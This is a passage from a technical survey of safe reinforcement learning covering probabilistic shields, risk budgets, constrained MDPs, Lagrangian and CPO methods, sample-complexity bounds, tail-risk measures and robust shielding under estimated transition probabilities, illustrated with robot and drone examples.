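A shield, as defined here, has too little information to tell whether a policy keeps the probability of an accident below the threshold. It works only from the history so far and the agent's current choice. In the left room, these are the same for a robot that would be careful in the right room and one that would not. The probability of an accident depends on the whole tree of possible runs, but the shield has access to only one path through it, so more computing power or a better algorithm would not help. The classical shield avoids this problem because its threshold is ν = 0, and any chance of an accident along a single path then proves the policy unsafe, whatever the agent would do elsewhere.

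A program that could read the agent's entire policy in advance would also avoid this limitation. It could calculate the policy's risk, leave the policy unchanged if the risk was at most ν, and otherwise replace it with the safest policy. But this requires a fixed policy that the program can evaluate in every situation, and shields are attractive largely because they don't need one.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

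The two guarantees cannot both be met in full, so Heck and colleagues describe two shields that keep one and weaken the other. Both shields keep a running total along the path and make an assumption about the missing branches of the tree.

The optimistic shield uses the assumption that the agent behaves as safely as possible on every other branch. At each step it calculates how much the agent's choice raises the lowest achievable risk, multiplies this by the probability of reaching that point, and adds the result to a total called the incurred risk. It permits a choice if the total stays within ν − V_min(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state. Otherwise it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

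In the corridor with the faulty gate, the allowance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first shortcut raises the lowest achievable risk from 0.1 to 0.19 and adds 0.09 to the total, so the shield permits it. The robot reaches the second junction with probability 0.9, so a second shortcut would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081. This would bring the total to 0.171, which exceeds the allowance, so the shield blocks the second shortcut. The robot ends up with a risk of 0.19, which the δ-shield could not achieve.

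The same shield fails in the two-room example. Pressing the fatal button on the left adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, exactly the allowance, so the shield permits it. It also permits the fatal button on the right, because that path has the same total, and the robot then breaks with probability 1. The shield leaves every safe policy unchanged, but it offers only weak safety, which means the choices along any one path are consistent with some safe policy.

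The pessimistic shield assumes the opposite, that the agent behaves as dangerously as possible on every other branch. It adds up how much the agent's choices have lowered the highest achievable risk, again weighted by the probability of reaching each point. The agent may take risks only once this total, the incurred safety, reaches V_max(s₀) − ν. This makes every policy safe. The shield is weakly permissive, meaning it may interfere whenever the choices so far are consistent with some unsafe policy.

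In the corridor, the pessimistic shield requires the robot to reduce its worst-case risk by 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 before taking a shortcut. Taking the first detour lowers that risk from 0.271 to 0.19, a reduction of 0.081, so the robot may then take the second shortcut. If the robot instead tries to take the first shortcut and then the second detour, the shield blocks the shortcut because the robot has not yet reduced the risk, even though both plans carry a risk of 0.19. In the two-room example, the shield blocks the fatal button in both rooms, which lowers the risk to 0, although the designers were willing to accept 0.5.

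Both shields extend the classical one, and all three are the same when ν = 0. They take little computation to run, since the running total needs only one update per step. But Heck and colleagues found in their experiments that the pessimistic shield permitted about the same actions as the classical shield, while the optimistic one blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions and had no advantage over the additive δ-shield.

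### Saturated shields

The pessimistic shield is stricter than the threshold requires. In the two-room example, a shield could permit the fatal button on the left and block it on the right. Every policy would then have a risk of at most 0.5, and permitting anything more would break the guarantee. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, meaning that it makes every policy safe and that any shield leaving the same policies unchanged, plus at least one more, would be unsafe.

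There are usually many saturated shields. For any number p between 0 and 1, a shield could let the robot press the fatal button with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. The worst-case probability of pressing it is always 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. None of these shields is more permissive than another in the sense of leaving a larger set of policies unchanged. They leave different sets of policies unchanged, so the designer has to choose.

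Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every threshold. For models with loops their proof relies on the axiom of choice, which establishes that an object exists without showing how to build it. They therefore approach one step by step:

1. Start with a shield that permits only the safest actions.
2. Take a situation and a choice from a log of the agent's behaviour, and add the choice to the list of exceptions.
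3. Calculate the highest risk of any policy that the enlarged list permits. If it exceeds ν, remove the exception again.
4. Repeat with the next entry in the log.

The shield is safe at every stage, so the designer can stop at any time. The order of the log matters, because an early exception can use up risk that a more useful one would need later.

The agent can also generate the log as it runs, provided that the shield changes only between runs. If the shield changed during a run, the problem in the two-room example would return. The robot would get an exception for whichever side it landed on, and although each exception is harmless on its own, the robot would break with probability 1. A new exception therefore takes effect only in the next run, so the room it applies to is fixed before the robot lands.

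Heck and colleagues tested these shields in the same four models they used for the classical shield. The table shows the results at ν = 0.2 for the greedy agent, which ignores safety. For each shield, it lists the remaining risk and the share of the agent's actions that the shield permits. The constructed shield is the one built from logs before use.

| Model | Risk without shield | Classical shield | Additive δ-shield | Constructed shield |
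|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.125 | 0; 2.0% | 0.125; 73.5% | 0.125; 96.8% |
| Power management | 0.479 | 0; 77.1% | 0.479; 100% | 0.097; 90.8% |
| Drone delivery, small | 0.240 | 0; 20.7% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 65.6% |
| Drone delivery, large | 0.912 | 0; 16.0% | 0.139; 91.5% | 0.200; 74.3% |

The δ-shield blocked nothing in two of the models and exceeded the threshold in both. In the large drone model it did better than the constructed shield on both risk and permissiveness, but its design did not guarantee this. The constructed shield always stayed within the threshold and permitted far more than the classical shield in three of the four models. The corridor model illustrates the impossibility theorem. The greedy agent's risk of 0.125 was already below the threshold of 0.2, yet the constructed shield still blocked about 3 per cent of its actions.

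The constructed shield gains less over the classical shield when the threshold is tighter. With ν = 0.05, it permitted 25.9 per cent of the greedy agent's actions in the small drone model, against 20.7 per cent for the classical shield, and in the corridor it permitted no more than the classical shield. For an agent that acts at random in the small drone model, it permitted no more than the classical shield even at ν = 0.2. Each exception applies to one exact history, and a random agent probably repeats its histories too rarely for the exceptions to help. A simpler variant that ignores the history permitted 81.2 per cent of the random agent's actions, compared with 72.2 per cent for the classical shield, at a risk of 0.027. In most other cases this variant permitted less.

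Heck and colleagues built the constructed shield from a million steps of the same agent they then tested, so its results are better than they would be with a different agent, which fewer of the exceptions would suit. The amount of data needed seems manageable, though, since 40,000 steps were enough in most cases to come close to the final permissiveness. The version that learns between runs did nearly as well while handling at least 700 decisions per second.

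### Carrying a risk budget in the state

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the problem of the missing branches by asking the agent about them. They add to each state a number q, the risk budget, which is an upper limit on the probability of an accident from that point on. A run starts with q = ν. At each step the agent chooses an action, possibly at random, and also declares a budget q′ for every state that might come next. The shield accepts only declarations that satisfy two conditions:

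- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most q.
- No state receives a budget below its own V_min, or below an upper bound on V_min if the exact value is unavailable.

A bad state has a V_min of 1, so it always uses up a budget of 1.

In the corridor with the faulty gate, the robot starts with a risk limit of 0.2. A shortcut leads to "broken" with probability 0.1 and to the next junction with probability 0.9. The limit declared for that junction, q′, must satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9q′ ≤ 0.2, so it can be at most 0.111. Taking a second shortcut with certainty would require a limit of 0.19 there. The robot can instead take the second shortcut with probability 0.12 and the detour otherwise, which brings its total risk to almost exactly 0.2. If it takes the detour at the first junction, it keeps the full limit of 0.2 and can then take the second shortcut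 with certainty.

The proof of safety is an induction on the number of steps. The probability of an accident within zero steps is at most q, since a bad state has a budget of 1. Suppose that, from every state, the probability of an accident within n steps is at most the budget. The probability of an accident within n + 1 steps is then at most the weighted average of the next budgets, which the shield keeps at or below q. The bound therefore holds for every n and for the whole run. It applies to any policy that depends only on the current state and budget, however badly trained, so it also holds during learning.

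Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that if the budgets use the exact V_min, the best policy in the enlarged model earns as much as the best safe policy in the original. If the budgets use an upper bound instead, the loss in reward goes to zero as the bound tightens, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below ν. Because rewards are discounted here and accidents are not, the best safe policy may have to depend on the past, and the budget supplies the memory this requires.

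The method assumes a finite MDP and exact knowledge of the part of it that affects safety. Like every shield in this section that allows some risk, it depends on the probabilities themselves, and errors in them must be handled separately. The enlarged model is also harder to learn, because the agent has to choose a set of budgets at each step.

The team trained agents with PPO in six simulated environments, with thresholds from 0.001 to 0.05 and up to about 100,000 states. They compared their method with unshielded PPO and with two algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which train a policy to keep its expected cost within a limit. The shielded agents stayed within the threshold throughout training in every environment. In four environments, where reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, their average reward reached 1 or almost 1. They learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO in most environments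 and much more slowly in two where the robot has to get around lava. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian seemed to learn the constraint, but neither optimised the reward in every environment.

This comparison favours the shield, because it receives a model of the dangers and the other two algorithms do not. Very low thresholds also seem hard for them. With the threshold relaxed to 0.5, CPO found the best policy in the two simplest environments, though more slowly than the shielded agent, while PPO-Lagrangian failed in both. In several other environments, neither algorithm converged within a million steps.

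"Safe throughout training" means here that the probability of a bad state stays below the threshold in each run, not over training as a whole. In the simplest grid world, training lasts 25,000 steps and a run has at most 100, so there are at least 250 runs. With a threshold ν of 0.05, the guarantee is compatible with a dozen or more accidents during training. These accidents do no harm in a simulation, but the designer of a physical robot would have to consider the number of training runs when choosing ν.

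### Two meanings of "permissive"

A shield that makes every policy safe without losing any achievable reward seems to contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues. In the two-room example with ν = 0.5, the budget method handles all four policies correctly. To press the fatal button only on the left, the robot declares a budget of 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, which averages 0.5. To press it only on the right, the robot declares 0 and 1. Pressing it in both rooms would require 1 and 1, which the shield rejects.

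This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the robot makes its declaration before the coin lands. When it enters the left room with a budget of 1, it has already given up the fatal button on the right. The shields covered by the theorem receive no such declaration, so in the left room they can't distinguish a robot that has given up the right-hand button from one that hasn't.

The two papers also use different criteria for permissiveness. For Heck and colleagues, a shield is permissive if it never changes the choices of an agent that is already safe. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require only that every safe policy has an equivalent in the enlarged model, where a learner can find it. This doesn't help an existing agent unless it can declare budgets, which agents trained in the original MDP can't do.

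A fixed rule could set the budgets on such an agent's behalf, for example by always giving each room 0.5. The result would be a shield in the sense of Heck and colleagues, so their theorem would apply. The robot could then press the fatal button with probability at most one half on either side, so the safe policy "fatal on the left, safe on the right" would be blocked. This shield is the saturated shield with p = 0.5. Like any saturated shield, it divides the risk between the rooms in advance, whereas the budget method lets the agent choose the division.

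The choice of method depends mostly on whether the designers can train the agent. If they can, the budget method is better because it gives up less reward. They don't need to trust the agent's declarations, since the shield checks that the declared budgets add up. An agent that divides its budget badly loses reward but stays within the threshold. If the designers are given a finished agent, a constructed shield is better, although it will sometimes overrule an agent that would have been safe without it.

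## Keeping expected cost within a budget

A probability threshold only separates runs with an accident from runs without one, but many harms come in amounts. A robot may scrape a wall, dent a door or wreck itself, and it may do the lesser damage several times in one run. A constrained MDP records such harm as a cost C(s, a) for each action, separate from the reward. The designers set a budget d, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected total cost stays within it:

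maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

A model can have several costs, each with its own budget. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) traces this framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman and calls it the prevalent one in safe reinforcement learning. Probability thresholds are a special case, because if breaking costs 1, everything else costs 0 and γ = 1, the expected cost is the probability of breaking.

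### A linear program over visits

The reward and cost of a policy depend only on how often it takes each action in each state. The occupancy measure records this as an expected, discounted number of visits:

x(s, a) = Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The expected reward is then Σ x(s, a) R(s, a) and the expected cost is Σ x(s, a) C(s, a). Both are linear in x, so the best policy within the budget is the solution of a linear program. The program maximises Σ x(s, a) R(s, a) subject to three conditions:

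- Σ x(s, a) C(s, a) ≤ d
- Σₐ x(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s
- x(s, a) ≥ 0

Here ρ(s) is the probability that a run starts in s. The equation for each state sets visits to that state equal to starts there plus transitions into it. Any x that meets the conditions comes from a memoryless policy that takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σ x(s, ·).

Some authors multiply x by 1 − γ so that it sums to 1. They then have to divide the reward and cost by 1 − γ, but the program that Kushwaha and colleagues print omits this step. With γ = 0.99, the omission makes the budget 100 times too large.

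For the robot on the building site, with γ = 1 and a budget of 0.05, the program has four variables, one for each action that matters:

- maximise 6·long + 8·slow + 10·fast
- long + go = 1 (the start)
- slow + fast = go (the ledge)
- 0.01·slow + 0.10·fast ≤ 0.05 (the budget)

The solution is long = 0, slow = 5/9 and fast = 4/9, with a reward of 8.89. This is the same coin-tossing robot that was best under a probability threshold of 0.05. On days when the coin comes up "fast", its risk is 0.10, twice the budget.

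With one budget, the robot needs to choose randomly in at most one state, between two actions. If a linear program has a solution, it has one with no more positive variables than constraints. The program here has one constraint per state plus one for the budget, and each positive variable corresponds to an action the robot uses in some state. An ordinary MDP needs only one action per state, so each budget adds at most one more action in total.

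In an ordinary MDP, the remainder of an optimal policy is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached, which is Bellman's principle of optimality. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) points out that limits on expected frequencies in a constrained MDP can lead to a unique optimal policy that violates this principle. In the example of the coin that sends a robot to a left or right room, each with a fatal button, suppose that only the left button pays a reward. With a budget of 0.5, the best plan is to press the left button whenever the robot lands in that room. Once the robot is there, the plan has an expected cost of 1, which is over the budget. A robot that replanned in that room with the same budget would press the button only half the time. An agent that replans midway therefore has to remember how the original plan divided the budget.

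### Why a fixed penalty gives a different result

No fixed penalty for breaking makes the robot cross fast 4/9 of the time, as the budget of 0.05 does.

| Rule | Optimal behaviour | Reward before penalty | Probability of breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty below 22.2 | Fast | 10 | 0.10 |
| Penalty between 22.2 and 200 | Slow | 8 | 0.01 |
| Penalty above 200 | Long way | 6 | 0 |
| Budget of 0.05 | Fast 4/9, slow 5/9 | 8.89 | 0.05 |

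The risk drops straight from 0.10 to 0.01 as the penalty rises past 22.2. At exactly 22.2, crossing fast, crossing slowly and every mixture of the two score 7.78, so the reward does not favour the mixture that uses up the budget over always crossing fast.

Achiam, Held and colleagues found a similar jump in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot incurred very high costs. With a coefficient of 5, it kept the cost down but never learned to earn any reward.

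A fixed penalty is still the better choice when designers know how much reward the harm is equivalent to. If replacing a broken robot uses up 50 units of reward, a penalty of 50 correctly makes the robot cross slowly, while a budget of 0.05 would make it take too many risks. A budget suits cases where nobody can express the harm in units of reward but people can agree on how much of it to accept.

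### Adjusting the penalty during training

Lagrangian methods search for the penalty while the agent learns. They combine reward and cost in one formula:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

For a fixed multiplier λ, maximising L is an ordinary MDP problem with reward R − λC. After each round, the algorithm raises λ if the policy overspent and lowers it if the policy underspent:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d))

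Suppose the step size α is 100 and λ starts at 0. The robot crosses fast and overspends by 0.05 each round, so λ rises by 5 per round until it reaches 25. The robot then crosses slowly, which underspends by 0.04, and λ falls by 4. λ then oscillates around 22.2. The rises and falls balance only if the robot crosses fast in 4/9 of the rounds, so the average over rounds is the solution of the linear program, although each round has a risk of either 0.10 or 0.01. To use the result, the robot has to draw one of its past policies at random for each trip.

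The method works because of strong duality, which means that with the right multiplier, the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. At λ = 22.2, the maximum of L is 7.78 + 22.2 × 0.05 = 8.89, the same as the optimum within the budget. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret the multiplier as a price, and raising the robot's budget by 0.01 would indeed raise this optimum by 0.22.

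During training, however, the policy can exceed the budget while λ is still too small. In tests by Achiam and colleagues, a Lagrangian method kept the four-legged robot roughly within its limit until about the 350th iteration, when the robot learned to run and its cost rose sharply. In simpler tasks, starting λ at 1,000 kept the cost within the limit but could greatly reduce the reward.

### What Constrained Policy Optimization proves

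Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep a neural network policy close to its cost budget at every update. CPO runs the current policy, records the states it visits, and estimates how a small change to the policy would affect reward and cost in those states. It then picks the change with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost fits the budget. The estimate ignores that a changed policy visits different states, so CPO only considers policies in a "trust region" around the current one. In this region, the average KL divergence between the new and current policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, is at most δ.

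If CPO could solve this problem exactly, the new policy would satisfy

J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step and then going back to the old one. The guarantee is weak when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it allows the expected cost to exceed the budget by about 1,400ε. If no step costs more than 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches about 0.07. The team also derived an update that keeps every policy within the budget if the first one is, but set it aside because its steps may be too small to be practical.

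The implementation makes further approximations, replacing reward and cost with linear estimates computed from samples, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to it. As safeguards, it shrinks each step until the sampled estimates meet the budget, and if the policy is already too far over budget, it makes an update that only reduces cost. It can also increase the cost by a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

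In simulations with a point mass, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, CPO generally held the cost near its limit, with rewards no worse than those of the Lagrangian method. Adding the extra predicted cost removed almost all of the remaining excess. The algorithm's own designers ran these tests, and CPO did less well in later tests by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. CPO is best regarded as a good heuristic whose theorem applies to an idealised version of the algorithm.

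### How much data a policy within the budget takes

Learning theory gives firmer results for finite models. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, studied a learner with a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. They compared two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy may fall short of the best reward by ε and overspend by ε. Under strict feasibility, it may not overspend at all. With S states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the learner needs this many samples:

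- relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²), the same as with no budget
- strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²)

The Slater constant ζ is the gap between the budget and the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve. Vaswani and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better on the strict problem in the worst case.

A learner in the real world has no such simulator and has to reach each state by acting. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) shows that this makes the problem no harder in the same sense. For undiscounted episodes of H steps, its algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes for the relaxed goal and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for the strict one, which is H²/ζ² times as many. For the robot, H = 2 and ζ = 0.05, so ruling out overspending multiplies the number of episodes by 1,600.

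The factor ζ appears because the learner has to use a budget lower than the true budget d. If it uses d − Δ, errors in its estimates no longer push the final policy over d, but it can lose up to ΔH/ζ of reward per episode. Liu and colleagues choose Δ so that this loss is at most ε/2. A smaller ζ therefore requires a smaller Δ and more precise estimates. If ζ is zero, no policy can meet a lower budget. For several budgets, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) assumes that a single policy keeps every expected cost strictly below its budget.

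"Zero violation" in these results describes the final policy. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues deliberately underestimates costs while it explores, and in their measure of total violation, episodes below budget offset episodes above it. Their final policy is a random mixture of all the training policies, some of which may individually exceed the budget. The algorithm also needs ζ as an input. A designer may not know ζ, but Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate it in their setting with extra samples.

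### Staying within the budget while learning

To keep every training episode within the budget, the learner needs to know a safe policy at the start. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) assume a known policy whose cost is at least ξ below the budget. Their algorithm runs this safe policy until it has collected enough data about the policy. In each episode after that, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the budget. If it is still unsure about the safe policy's margin, it runs the safe policy again.

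The long way is such a policy for the robot, with ξ = 0.05. Even if the robot knows nothing about the ledge, it can cross it with probability 0.05 and take the long way otherwise, because the expected cost is at most 0.05 even if crossing always breaks the robot. As the robot gathers data, its pessimistic estimate of the cost of crossing falls, and it can cross more often. The guarantee covers only expected cost, so the robot may still break on its first crossing.

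With high probability, every episode's policy meets the budget and the total reward lost over K episodes grows in proportion to √K/ξ, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero as K grows. The algorithm applies to linear constrained MDPs, in which a limited number of known features determine rewards, costs and transitions. Its computing time doesn't depend on the number of states. Nobody knows whether the factor 1/ξ is avoidable.

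Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, extend the idea to continuous states and actions with an algorithm called SOOPER. At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the next action and then following a known cautious policy. If the sum reaches the budget, it switches to the cautious policy. The team proves that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof assumes, among other things, Gaussian noise, known limits on how sharply the dynamics can change, and a learned model whose error bars contain the true dynamics. It also assumes that the cautious policy costs no more than the best safe policy from any state. In tests in simulation and on real hardware, SOOPER did better than rival methods on both safety and reward, but those tests used neural network models, and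 the accuracy of their error bars has to be checked by experiment.

Another option is to let the agent exceed the budget early on. The algorithm in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with an estimation phase in which its policies may be unsafe. With high probability, all later policies meet the constraints, so total violation stops growing after that phase. This is reasonable if the estimation phase takes place in a laboratory, or if exceeding the budget wastes fuel rather than injuring people.

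### Rare disasters and late ones

A plan can satisfy a budget on expected discounted cost even if few people would call it safe. The table shows three plans under different measures, with γ = 0.99 for the discounted measure.

| Plan | Discounted expected cost | Undiscounted expected cost | Highest expected cost in one step | Mean cost of the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of harm for certain, at once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
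| 1% chance of 100 units, at once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 100 units for certain, at step 500 | 0.66 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three plans fit a discounted budget of 1. The certain disaster at step 500 even has a lower discounted cost than a scratch today, because 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is only 0.0066. If a catastrophe costs 1 and the budget is 0.05, the agent may cause one with certainty at any step from 299 onwards. Over long runs, the discounted cost of entering a failure state can therefore be far lower than the probability of failure, although Kushwaha and colleagues say it is "essentially" that probability.

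Discounting is correct if each step carries a 1 per cent chance that the run ends for some unrelated reason. The agent would then have a 0.66 per cent chance of still being active at step 500. In most applications, though, designers choose γ to make learning stable, regardless of how long the agent will run.

The obvious fix is to leave costs undiscounted. *The expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* (Dufour, Horiguchi and Piunovskiy, 2012) shows that memoryless randomised policies are still sufficient if rewards are undiscounted too. If rewards are still discounted, the best policy may need memory. Total costs can also be infinite when a run never ends, so *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) restricts its duality result to models that rule this out, such as those in which the process eventually ends. A fixed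 horizon of H steps avoids infinite costs, but the amount of data needed for strict feasibility then grows with H⁵.

For agents that run indefinitely, designers can limit the average cost per step. A late harm then counts as much as an early one, but a single harm has no effect on an average over infinitely many steps. To register a catastrophe, designers have to assign a cost of 1 to every step spent in the failed state, which makes the average cost equal to the probability of ever failing. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) analyses the average-cost case, where the Slater constant again affects how much data the learner needs.

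*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) limits the expected cost of each step, so the agent can't offset excess cost at one step with lower cost at another. The method doesn't need to know a safe policy in advance, but one must exist from the initial state. It allows violations during exploration and bounds their total. Kitamura and colleagues warn that step-wise limits can be too conservative, since a drone may safely draw a lot of power for a moment as long as it doesn't drain its battery. A step-wise limit on expected cost can also allow rare, large costs, because a 1 per cent chance of a 100-unit cost counts as only 1 unit.

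A limit on tail risk can rule out a 1 per cent chance of 100 units of harm while allowing a certain harm of 1 unit, even though both have the same expected cost. One measure of tail risk is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 5 per cent. At that level, the gamble has a CVaR of 20 and the certain harm has a CVaR of 1, so a limit of 10 excludes only the gamble. The choice of level matters because a 0.1 per cent chance of 100 units has a CVaR of only 2 at 5 per cent and would be allowed.

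A constraint on the tail of the cost distribution can't be written into the linear program, because an occupancy measure contains only average visits. A robot that scrapes one wall in every run can have the same averages as one that scrapes two walls in every other run, even though their tails differ. Kushwaha and colleagues note that tail constraints usually need specialised algorithms. They also need more data, since a thousand runs contain only ten from the worst 1 per cent.

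The gamble stays within the budget because the cost function adds scratches and disasters together. It is often simpler to give disasters their own budget. If a disaster has a separate undiscounted cost of 1 and the budget for it is 0.001, the gamble fails because its expected disaster cost is 0.01. The problem is still a linear program as long as the rewards are undiscounted too.

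## Estimating the transition probabilities from data

The shields that tolerate some risk, and the linear program for a cost budget, take the transition probabilities as given, but in practice someone has to estimate them. Suppose the robot breaks with probability 0.01 each time it crosses the ledge slowly. A tester who sends it across 100 times has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no breaks, and would then estimate the probability as 0. A shield built from that estimate would treat slow crossing as free of risk. The safety theorem would still hold for the estimated model, but the real robot could break. The usual solution is to replace each estimate with a range that very probably contains the true value, and to prove safety for every value in the range.

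### An interval for one probability

A confidence interval is a range of values for an unknown probability, computed from data. At 95 per cent confidence, if the experiment were repeated many times, at least 95 per cent of the computed ranges would contain the true probability, whatever it is. The allowed error, τ, is then 0.05.

If the robot breaks k times in n crossings, the simplest interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply to every transition of a model:

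k/n ± √(ln(2/τ) / 2n)

For 10 breaks in 1,000 crossings, the margin is 0.043, so the interval runs from 0 to 0.053. It is this wide because the formula ignores how little the frequency of a rare event varies. The Clopper-Pearson interval takes this into account and runs from 0.005 to 0.018 for the same data. Its upper end is the break probability at which the chance of seeing 10 or fewer breaks is τ/2, and its lower end is the one at which the chance of seeing 10 or more is τ/2.

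### What rare events cost

If the robot breaks with probability p, it survives n crossings with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean crossings, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this falls to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

To certify a failure probability of one in a million, a tester therefore needs about three million trials of that action in that state without a failure. At one crossing per minute, nonstop, this takes almost six years. If one trial ends in a break, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million trials. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval gives an upper bound of 3.7/n instead of 3/n because it reserves half of the allowed error for the lower end. With Hoeffding's inequality, the tester would need about 1.8 trillion trials. A simulator produces trials faster, but they measure the simulator's transition probabilities, which may differ from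 the real ones.

A safety proof also needs all the intervals to be correct at once. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities, so a model with 1,000 transitions and a total error probability of 0.05 allows each interval 0.00005. The bound after n clean trials then rises from 3.7/n to 10.6/n, so each action needs about three times as many trials to reach the same bound. Having to test every action in every state separately increases the total number of trials more.

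### Worst-case risk in a robust MDP

Together, the intervals form an interval MDP, a common kind of robust MDP. Any set of probabilities that stays inside the intervals and adds up to 1 for each action is a possible world. To find the worst-case risk, one imagines an adversary who picks the probabilities after the agent has picked its action:

V(s) = minₐ max_μ Σ μ(s′) V(s′)

Here μ ranges over the distributions that the intervals allow for action a in state s, and bad states have the value 1. Value iteration still works, with the maximum over μ as an extra step, which is easy for intervals. The adversary assigns every next state its lower bound, then gives the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper bounds.

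Suppose the robot takes a muddy path. It breaks with a probability between 0.005 and 0.02, gets stuck with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and gets through with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. A stuck robot later breaks with probability 0.05. The lower bounds add up to 0.705, which leaves 0.295 for the adversary to distribute. It adds 0.015 to "broken" and 0.2 to "stuck", bringing both to their upper bounds, and adds the remaining 0.08 to "through". The worst-case risk of breaking is therefore 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.035.

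This calculation is pessimistic because it treats every estimate as wrong in the harmful direction at once. It becomes less pessimistic as data accumulate.

### Robust shielding

In the budget method for known models, the shield checks that the average of the risk budgets declared for the next states, weighted by the transition probabilities, is at most the current budget. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to robust MDPs by checking this average under the worst transition probabilities the adversary can choose. In the extension, the budget for a state s must be at least β(s), an upper bound on the lowest risk the agent can achieve from s against the adversary.

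The table shows this shield applied to the robot with ν = 0.05, assuming that the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities. The bounds are the upper ends of 95 per cent Clopper-Pearson intervals, so both hold simultaneously with at least 90 per cent confidence.

| Test crossings at each speed | Upper bound, slow | Upper bound, fast | Best permitted policy | Reward | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
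| 100 | 0.054 | 0.176 | Slow 92%, long way 8% | 7.84 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.120 | Fast 31%, slow 69% | 8.62 | 0.038 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.106 | Fast 40%, slow 60% | 8.81 | 0.046 |
| Probabilities known | 0.010 | 0.100 | Fast 44%, slow 56% | 8.89 | 0.050 |

The robot pays for missing data with reward and stays within the threshold throughout.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if β at the initial state is at most ν, every policy that obeys the shield keeps the probability of a violation at or below ν, whatever the adversary does. An agent that obeys the shield also always has a permitted choice.

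They prove near-optimality as well. For every policy that is safe in the robust MDP, some policy that obeys the shield earns at most 2Bε less, where B is the largest total reward or loss possible in a run and

ε = g / (g + ν − β(s₀))

The number g is the largest gap between β and the exact worst-case minimum risk. If the computation is exact, g is 0 and the shield causes no loss of reward. With a gap of 0.0001 and a slack ν − β(s₀) of 0.02, the loss is at most 1 per cent of B. If the shield works on a simplified model, from which the designers have left out details irrelevant to safety, the theorem also requires each history in the simplified model to correspond to only one history in the full model.

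### From the robust MDP to the real one

Suppose the intervals contain all the true probabilities with 95 per cent confidence. If they do, the unknown MDP is one of the adversary's options, so a policy that is safe against all of those options is also safe in the unknown MDP.

The theorem gives no guarantee if the data are misleading. With 95 per cent confidence and ν = 0.01, the overall chance of an accident, calculated before anyone collects the data, could therefore be as high as 0.06. A designer who wants a small ν also needs high confidence, but raising it from 95 to 99.9999 per cent takes at most about four times as many trials.

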